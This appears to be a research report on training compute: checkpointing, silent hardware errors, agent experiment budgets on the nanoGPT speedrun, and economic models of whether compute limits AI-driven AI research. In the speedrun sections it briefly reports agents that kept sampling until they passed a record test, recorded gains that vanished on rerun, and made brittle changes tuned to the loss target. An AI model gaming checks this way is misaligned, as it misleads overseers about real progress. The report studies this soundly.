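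The Solar Open run lost an average of 0.98 hours of training per stop. Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds in the main phase, so the interval under Young's rule would have been 45 minutes, but the saves were 133 minutes apart. Lablup estimates that saving and repeated work took 2.2% of training time. At the best interval, they would have taken about 1.3%. The difference is roughly 11 hours over the campaign, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

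Getting the job running again took longer than repeating the lost work. Training resumed a median of 3.3 hours after a stop when a person restarted the job and 1.9 hours when an automatic retry succeeded, which happened only four times. Loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. At larger scale, GPUs also have to re-establish their connections, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). *MoFa* (2025) notes that a software fault may require restarting only the affected part of a job, while other failures force the system to reschedule every machine.

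Early in the project, loading the data to start the job took more than eight hours on 60 machines, although tests on two to four machines had shown nothing unusual. The teams found that many small reads were overwhelming the storage system, and they cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. Before that fix, each restart could have taken longer than the work it recovered.

Automatic retries worked when the fault was temporary. Lablup recorded 12 chains of retries, and four of them resumed training, three after a single retry. Most of the other eight hit software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix, and one chain failed 30 times in a row. Lablup reports that the failed chains used about 35 GPU-hours, but also that they took up 2.7% of total training time. That percentage equals about 35 hours of the whole job, so they probably used nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. Lablup suggests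 waiting longer after each failed retry and using the GPU's error code to decide whether to retry, reset the GPU or call an operator.

A job on 100,000 GPUs needs a way to continue when some of them fail, because going back to the last checkpoint each time would take too long. *PHOENIX* reports that a failure at this scale stalls the whole job for about ten minutes, and that the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If failures came at random, on average every 18 minutes, the job would reach its next checkpoint without a failure only 16% of the time. If it went back to the last checkpoint after each failure, it would need about 150 minutes to make 33 minutes of progress.

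### Errors older than the last checkpoint

Some hardware faults produce wrong numbers without any error message. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that this silent corruption could affect Gemini's training every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. The size of the first jump in the loss doesn't reliably show which kind has occurred.

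ByteRobust, a system for keeping large training jobs running, recorded 38,236 failures with an explicit error signal and 5,948 without one over three months on 9,600 GPUs. It detected the failures without a signal by watching for fivefold jumps in the loss or in the size of the model's updates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the fault had already affected training by the time these jumps appeared.

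Frequent checks keep this damage small. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied corruption in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They built a lightweight detector that flags suspicious updates, and found that recomputing only the latest training step was enough to limit the harm. Zhao and colleagues' formula supports this approach when the overhead of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers. Checking less often then saves no overhead, and the best interval is one step.

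If an error goes unnoticed for long enough, the program may save it in every checkpoint it keeps, and the run then has to start again from zero. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate this risk for a hypothetical machine that has an error every 8.8 hours, takes an average of 17.5 minutes to detect it, and keeps its last three checkpoints. If each save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and a ten-day job has about a one in 2,600 chance of having to restart from zero. If each save takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to about one half, because the three checkpoints cover much less time. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 with one-minute saves requires an interval of 111 minutes, which raises the share of wasted time from 9.6% to 15%.

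Keeping more checkpoints also lowers the risk but takes more storage. Each Solar Open checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, and the cluster's storage use grew by 510 terabytes in 55 days. Aupy and colleagues also propose running a check immediately before a save, so that at least one saved state is always good.

A full check of a training run may require an evaluation on real tasks, which can take far longer than a save. If the check in the 100-hour example took two hours instead of half an hour, the best interval would be about ten hours and the run would take 147 hours instead of 122. When checks take this much longer than saves, the agent should save more often than it checks. If an evaluation fails, the agent can then find the last good checkpoint by binary search over those saved since the last passed evaluation. With eight segments between evaluations, this takes three tests.

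### Errors that a rerun repeats

The formula assumes that a repeated segment has a new chance to succeed. A bug in the training code breaks this assumption. If the program has paired inputs with the wrong labels from the start, every checkpoint is bad, and resuming from any of them reproduces the failure. The agent has to fix the code and train again from scratch.

When a bug takes effect partway through a run, the agent can keep the training done before that point. If a mistake in the learning-rate schedule begins at hour 60, the agent can correct it and resume from the last checkpoint before then. The agent first has to find out when the error began to affect the run, and earlier checkpoints and logs help with this.

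If an experiment's design is wrong, all of the training may be worthless even though no step failed. An agent that trains on the wrong data for its question can keep the evaluation code and perhaps the baseline runs, but not the model. Checking the design early can reduce this loss, but saving checkpoints does not.

For small runs, catching design flaws early matters more than recovering from hardware faults. On one GPU with a hardware fault every 30,000 hours, the formula gives an interval of about 122 hours between half-hour checks, so a 100-hour run would need only a final one. If there is also a 30% chance that the design is wrong in a way that an evaluation at hour five would reveal, spending half an hour on that evaluation saves 28.5 hours on average, because a flawed run can be stopped early. The savings depend on the flaw being visible by then, and a poor choice of training data may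 not show until much later.

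## Does a larger experiment budget buy better research?

Pilot runs, stopping rules and checkpoints let an agent make more attempts with the same money, but the extra attempts may not produce better research. The most direct evidence comes from studies that gave agents and people larger and larger budgets for the same task.

### Agents lead early, people lead later

RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks with an eight-hour cap, provided an early comparison of agents and human experts in 2024. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, slightly lower with eight hours, and half as high with 32 hours. Agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while people started more slowly and kept improving. This pattern may last longer than the scores themselves, which are out of date as a measure of ability because the agents used language models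 that are now about two years old.

A 32-hour score in RE-Bench is the best score among several separate attempts that add up to 32 hours, such as four attempts of eight hours. Nobody worked on one task for 32 hours. This method requires picking out the best attempt, which is easy in RE-Bench because every task has a numerical score. Each attempt starts fresh, without lessons from earlier failures, so the method probably understates what one long project would achieve.

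In a note on measuring agents, METR (2026) adds that one long run and several separate runs are comparable only if an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects to happen. Brilliantov and colleagues' test of different time limits suggests that expectations do affect behaviour.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the human above it. The budget covers all the costs of the work, including the agent's GPU time and tokens.

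The first application was the nanoGPT speedrun track that ranks entries by training time. It suits the purpose because a training run takes less than two minutes and the 82 records up to April 2026 form a fairly steady series.

To estimate the cost of human-made improvements, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together sped up training by 9.8%, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the code changes and discussions to estimate the human effort behind every record, which came to 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

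The model's estimate is not an independent check on the interviews, because its correction comes from them. The correction's 95% confidence interval, from 1.07 to 2.62, corresponds to roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The true cost could well be higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which is 28 hours for each of his 18 records and roughly doubles the time per record. Some records drew on published papers, whose authors' time METR didn't count.

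### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR tested six language models, starting each from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. For a run that spent the full budget, that is $7,000 to $9,000, which buys 1,560 to 2,000 GPU-hours at Nebius' price, or about half the GPU-hours available from 32 GPUs in five days.

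Afterwards, METR reran every solution reported as progress at least 40 times. The gains recorded for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, gains equal to one or two typical human records. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

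The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of the Opus speedup and half of the GPT-5.5 speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's faster loading of training data, which it found by timing the steps in its own logs. He rejected other changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. By his count, the acceptable gains were about 0.9% for Opus and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which humans could have produced for about $2,250 and $1,250.

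The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human rate changes the Opus horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest rate GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Opus. The $14,400 is also more than any run spent. It is the human price of a 1.44% gain, so it assumes that the agent would have found nothing more after its $10,000 ran out. The measured gains of 1–1.5% are therefore more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

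METR thinks its harness wasted money on experiments and that a better one would make these gains cheaper but not much larger. Starting from record 78 may have put the agents at a disadvantage, because that record already included some changes that AI systems had found. METR also tried starting from the older record 12, but it left those runs out after finding evidence that the models knew later records from their training data, which would have given the agents an advantage.

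The study has one run per model and covers only work without human help. It also doesn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

### The best of many noisy runs

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 recorded progress that didn't exist because they tried many changes and kept the ones that scored best. As with the 27 equally good settings in the earlier example, the best of several useless changes will, by chance, score above their average. With one run each, the best of ten scores about 1.5σ above the average and the best of 100 about 2.5σ above, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, and the best of 650 useless ones would score about 3.1σ above the average. An agent's best recorded score therefore keeps rising as it runs more experiments, even if none of its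 changes help.

When some changes do help, the winner's score is part improvement and part luck. Suppose the true effects of the changes average zero and vary with standard deviation τ, and the agent runs each change m times. If the effects and the noise both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the winner's measured gain is on average

τ²/(τ² + σ²/m).

More runs per change raise this share but leave fewer changes to choose from. The table shows five ways to divide 64 runs, with σ = 0.005, as in the earlier examples, and τ = 0.0025.

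| Changes tested | Runs of each | Measured gain of the winner | Real gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.0131 | 0.0026 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0030 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0031 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0044 | 0.0029 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0023 |

Testing 16 changes four times each gives the largest real gain. An agent that looks only at its best recorded score would instead test 64 changes once each, although four-fifths of the recorded gain would be luck. The real gain would be about a sixth smaller, and the agent would have no measure of its size.

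Checking results uses GPU-hours that could otherwise go to retrying experiments. METR told its agents to explore with few runs and confirm promising changes with eight. Eight runs from record 78 cost about $7 of GPU time, so confirming all 650 variants would have cost about $4,450, nearly half the budget. If each run took eight hours on one GPU, eight runs would cost $288, and $4,450 would pay for only 15 confirmations.

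Errors can accumulate when each round of a search starts from the previous round's winner. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test of two methods that improve an agent through repeated small changes, with eight searches for each. The searches scored each version once per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When the researchers rescored every version eight times, most of the recorded gain disappeared. In single rounds, the methods chose between versions about as well as chance, and separate searches drifted further apart with every round.

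*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that all build on one shared best program. A candidate that beats this program by more than 2σ replaces it immediately. If the gain is smaller, a second run with a new seed has to confirm it. This rule is meant to guard against lucky scores, but about one in 44 candidates that are only as good as the best program would still score more than 2σ too high on the first run. Later candidates would then have to beat that inflated score.

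*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a paper on spacecraft control, uses a stricter rule. The system first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. At the end, it reruns the few best candidates on seeds the search never used. It credits a gain only if the gain is at least twice the noise and the candidate meets the safety limit on every new seed.

The number of runs needed also depends on the researcher's goal. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that a few attempts are enough to pick a good result, as long as someone first checks that they followed the rules. Ranking two agent setups takes tens of runs.

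### Longer runs by newer models

Prime Intellect's 153 speedrun sessions include the newer models. Each session ran on eight H200s for up to about eight days. The sessions used the track that counts training steps instead of time, where fewer is better. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and the best human entry, which was still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives each model's result after 24 hours and at the end of its best run. The table shows these results as the share of the gap between the baseline and the human entry that each model closed.

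| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

All five models kept improving after the first day, but more slowly. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and about 37 a day after that, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 130 to about 23 a day. Opus 4.8 slowed least, from 110 to 81 a day. Fable's run occupied eight GPUs for a total of about 1,670 GPU-hours, or about $7,500 at Nebius' H100 price, which is similar to METR's sums. The results can't be converted into expenditure horizons because nobody estimated the cost of the human entries on this track.

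The comparison is noisy. Two runs by the same model in the same harness ended the first day about 54 steps apart, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, which makes the first-day results look better than a typical run's.

Most of the models had similar ideas, and the best and worst runs differed mainly in how the agents tested them. Weak models dropped an idea after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Strong models ran borderline changes on three seeds and saved the eight-run test for changes likely to pass it. They also removed components that had stopped helping and retried old failures after the rest of the program had changed. One such retry by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

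Some agents found that they could compare programs with fewer runs by using the same seed for both. They noticed that two runs of the same program with the same seed still end at slightly different losses, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable, but that this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. If it were a third as large, comparing two programs on a shared seed would take only a ninth as many runs for the same precision. The saving shrinks if a seed that lowers one program's loss doesn't also lower the other's.

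To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times on seeds it couldn't change and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly below the 3.28 target. According to Prime Intellect, a program would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand claims. Earlier agents had kept running more samples until they passed the test.

### Five attempts and a perfect judge

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, measured the value of repeated attempts using AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from four published machine-learning papers. They deleted functions from the papers' code, and an agent had to rewrite them, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the originals. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 of tokens, and the researchers shortened some experiments to fit these limits.

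With one function missing, GPT-4o solved 35.3% of 85 tasks in a single attempt and 48.2% in at least one of five attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. If GPT-4o's attempts had been independent, each with a 35.3% chance of success, at least one of five would have succeeded on 89% of tasks. Its failures were therefore correlated, much as in the earlier examples.

When the agent attempts each task once, it solves about one task per 2.8 attempts. If it then makes up to four more attempts at the tasks it failed, it needs as many as 20 attempts for each additional task it solves.

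Even this assumes that a correct attempt can always be identified, because the five-attempt figures count a task as solved if any attempt matched the true results. A researcher with a new question has no true results to compare with. When Kim and colleagues had the model choose among its own attempts, the pass rate rose only part of the way to the five-attempt figures.

Much longer series of attempts show the same difference. METR's note on metrics quotes figures for AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Contest problems have test cases that identify a correct program. The note also cites Brown and colleagues, who found that without such a check, common ways of choosing among attempts stop giving better results after several hundred attempts.

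More attempts can still be worthwhile when success depends on a rare insight. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of the same agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, on each of six scientific benchmarks. Where the gains came from better engineering, they were much the same in every run, so three of the four runs added almost nothing. On the PFDelta benchmark, however, the gain depended on an unusual way of stating the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. If each run has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one run does is 75% with two runs and 94% with four.

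### Ideas, compute and low-hanging fruit

The human contributors whom METR interviewed did not want more GPUs. Each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time across all their records, or about $170 to $500 per record. By comparison, 24 hours of labour cost about $3,600. They ran most experiments on one GPU and used eight only at the end. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For one record he tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked.

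GPU time was therefore roughly 4–12% of the cost of a human record, compared with 70–90% for METR's agents. The agents spent much of their money on varying numbers such as the length of the learning-rate schedule, which produces many candidates but few new ideas. The interviews are biased, though, because METR spoke to two people who had succeeded at a contest with runs of less than two minutes. Researchers who need a week of training to test an idea might answer differently.

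Agents also had trouble finding their own ideas in an earlier experiment. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 H200-hours. They read the public entries of human contestants and cut the step count to 2,930, when the human record was 2,990. When the harness accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

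If an agent beats a human with a $1,000 budget, it might seem that running it twice would give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it doesn't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person is slower and can reach them all. If the agent's work costs x_A and the human's costs x_H, the share of apples left is

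λe^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H),

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which a dollar of agent or human work finds them.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person, who finds 1/10,000 of the remaining improvements per dollar. The first $1,790 spent on the agent finds 33% of all improvements, which would cost about $4,050 using a person. Another $1,790 spent on the agent finds only 5.6% more, because it has already found most of the improvements it can reach. Spending that money on a person instead finds 10.9% more. The best plan is to stop the agent after $1,790 and pay people from then on.

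The expenditure horizon in this example is much later, at about $5,070, where an agent alone and a person alone would each have found about 40%. A laboratory that kept paying for the agent until that point would therefore waste most of the last $3,300. METR suggests an alternative measure, the money saved by switching at the best point, which is about $2,260 here.

A better model plateaus at a higher level, so the theory predicts a burst of gains with each new generation, followed by another plateau. The speedrun records up to early 2026 fit this prediction. Contributions from AI systems included faster library calls, a gain of about 1.2%, and two merged GPU operations, a gain of about 0.9%. Muon, an optimizer that people invented for the speedrun, cut training time by 21%. Karpathy's autoresearch agent also found mostly adjustments to known settings.

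Some newer evidence fits this pattern less well. In METR's study, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of the budget, into the thousands of dollars. Each extra dollar therefore added less, but the gains showed no ceiling. Fable 5 was also still finding improvements after a week.

The share of improvements that agents can reach is also uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that the improvements agents could find in March 2026 were equivalent to about a week of professional work, and in another passage about a month. METR's July runs produced gains equivalent to 16 to 24 hours of human work, although those agents started from a program that other agents had already improved.

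The model treats progress as the result of thinking and leaves out the cost of experiments. It also ignores the possibility that a human discovery opens up new improvements for agents. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents can achieve less in pre-training large models than in prompting or harness design, because testing a pre-training change at full scale takes a long, expensive run.

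## Does the cost of experiments limit how far AI can speed up AI research?

A full-scale training run is expensive, but AI companies spend several times as much on the research that leads up to it. Denain and Wu (2026) compare the two costs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these companies' final runs from the computation used to train each published model, and took the OpenAI figures from an earlier Epoch estimate.

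| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Nobody has published how much of this money went to failed runs. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs and debugging only as reasons research uses GPUs less efficiently than final runs do. If a fifth of OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion had gone to failed or idle jobs, they would have cost about $900 million, nearly twice as much as all its final runs.

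The shares are rough because they depend on assumed GPU prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, one of which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company copying methods from the leaders should need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but a company with far more research labour and the same GPUs might still make substantial extra progress.

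### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a version of that question. They imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

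Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of jobs waiting for compute, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Forethought, a research organisation, still summarises their estimates of the overall speed-up as 2 to 20 times. The table converts each answer into a multiple. The last three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

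| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× over 3 years, 3× over 30 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× over 3 years, about 3× over 10 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3× over 3 years, 5–10× over 10 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

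Researcher 5's three savings multiply to a speed-up of at most 1.45 times, so most of that person's overall speed-up must come from elsewhere. The interviewees named some work that needs little compute, such as prompting, building tools around a model, and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task. They disagreed about how much it would help if companies allocated people and GPUs better. Researcher 3 thought this might speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, but Researcher 4 thought it "doesn't matter very much".

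The interviewees expected small experiments to gain more from AI than large ones. Small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, and researchers remove most bugs at small scale before they launch a large run. One interviewee counted a badly chosen question as a bug and thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a lot. The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks, and they were guessing about a world very unlike their own.

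### A formula for the bottleneck

Both sides of the dispute use a production function, an economist's formula for how inputs combine into output:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r).

Y is the pace at which AI algorithms improve, K is the compute for experiments and L is cognitive labour, from people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and Y grows without limit as L does.

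If r is negative, the amount of compute limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. As labour L grows, L^r shrinks towards zero and progress Y approaches a^(1/r) × K, where K is compute. With a = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, unlimited labour speeds up progress at most 5.7 times at r = −0.4 and 32 times at r = −0.2.

| r | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
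| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs in which only some parts get faster. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and half on everything else, cutting the time for everything else to zero only doubles its speed. A value of r above −1 means that labour also makes the experiments more productive.

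The interviewees estimated that 900 times as much labour would make research 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to values of r from −1 to about −0.07. That covers nearly the whole disputed range, so the interviews do little to narrow it.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that if AI research resembles American manufacturing, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before it had improved efficiency even tenfold. Economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in manufacturing there is 0.7. This elasticity measures how far firms switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. It equals 1/(1 − r), so 0.7 means an r of about −0.4.

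The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight a. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, a equals compute's current share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds all count as compute, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 at r = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at r = −0.2.

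### Can labour make up for missing compute?

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues for a higher ceiling on how far AI can speed up AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimates are a poor guide to this loop because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while the loop would raise labour by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

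Estimates over longer periods tend to put r closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks, while an industry might take decades.

His most direct argument is that a maximum speed-up below 10 times is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because a company with unlimited labour could fix bugs before launch, design better experiments, stop runs early, work at smaller scale, and optimise all its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. He also points out that AI needs only one route to rapid progress to escape the bottleneck, and better tools around existing models might provide one.

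Some of these points only make the manufacturing figure less reliable, so r could as easily be lower as higher. The claim about ceilings rests on Davidson's judgement and his conversations with researchers. The gains from cutting waste measured in earlier sections are small next to a 30-fold speed-up. In the worked examples, accurate pilot runs and stopping rules cut the compute per success by a third to a half, and eliminating all the waste in ComputeWise would slightly less than double the useful work per GPU-hour. Each of these gains can be made only once. Most of the speed-up would have to come from better ideas and from experiments that stay informative as they shrink.

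Davidson concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would hardly slow the early part of an intelligence explosion but could slow it a lot later. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better algorithms alone could within a year match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute. He describes the essay as a rough research note.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

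Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, then

ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant,

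where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix at all.

The first version of the model gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour replace each other easily, r is about 0.6, and there is no ceiling. The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, assuming that bigger models need bigger experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra near-frontier experiments would not speed up progress.

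The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. In the first version, companies bought more compute as it got cheaper, so compute appears to replace labour. In the second, they kept buying experiments as the price rose, so they seem to need both experiments and staff.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In Epoch's estimate for the same company and year, other research cost about nine times as much as the final runs, so the two sources probably define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. The assumption also determines the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the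 input whose effect the second version is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first version has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of the company's training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, and it changed σ completely. Neither estimate is reliable enough to determine r.

### When discoveries make experiments cheaper

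The production function describes a single moment. It gives the pace of progress for a certain amount of compute and labour, but it doesn't include the effect of today's discoveries on tomorrow's inputs. Whitfill and Wu put it inside a second equation for that reason:

growth in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is the production function introduced earlier. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later discovery, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and θ is a constant. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

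If only labour grows this way and r is negative, F hits its ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, human researchers alone would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. When training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same GPUs. K and L then both double, so F doubles too, whatever the value of r. At r = −0.4 and a = 0.5, 100 times as much labour speeds up progress 3.9 times. If discoveries then make experiments and AI researchers ten times as efficient, the predicted speedup rises to 39 times, far above the fixed-compute ceiling of 5.7.

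This doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may still get harder to find. The condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ > 1. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If both inputs grow with A, a tenfold improvement in algorithms multiplies the algorithms' percentage growth rate by 1.6. If labour has already reached its ceiling and compute stays fixed, the same improvement cuts that growth rate to about a third.

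The extra experiments may not be the ones researchers need. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current model, better algorithms improve both in proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same and the original limit still applies. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which is also the question behind the earlier evidence on scaling up from pilot runs.

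Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues list are consistent with the experiments becoming scarcer. The compute used in large training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of such runs the world's chips could support would shrink by roughly a fifth to a third each year. But Davidson's reply is weaker for any one company, since the leading companies may have bought a growing share of the chips.

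Other evidence suggests that scale matters for finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in pre-training reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models and only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case where algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, an automated laboratory with fixed hardware would eventually stop improving its models. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were looking for them, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones.

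### How strong would the feedback have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for r. They ask instead how much a better model has to speed up research before progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute. Their yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

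(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the first number to about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that level, one extra point raises research effort by about 15%, which eventually improves algorithms by the same proportion and adds another point.

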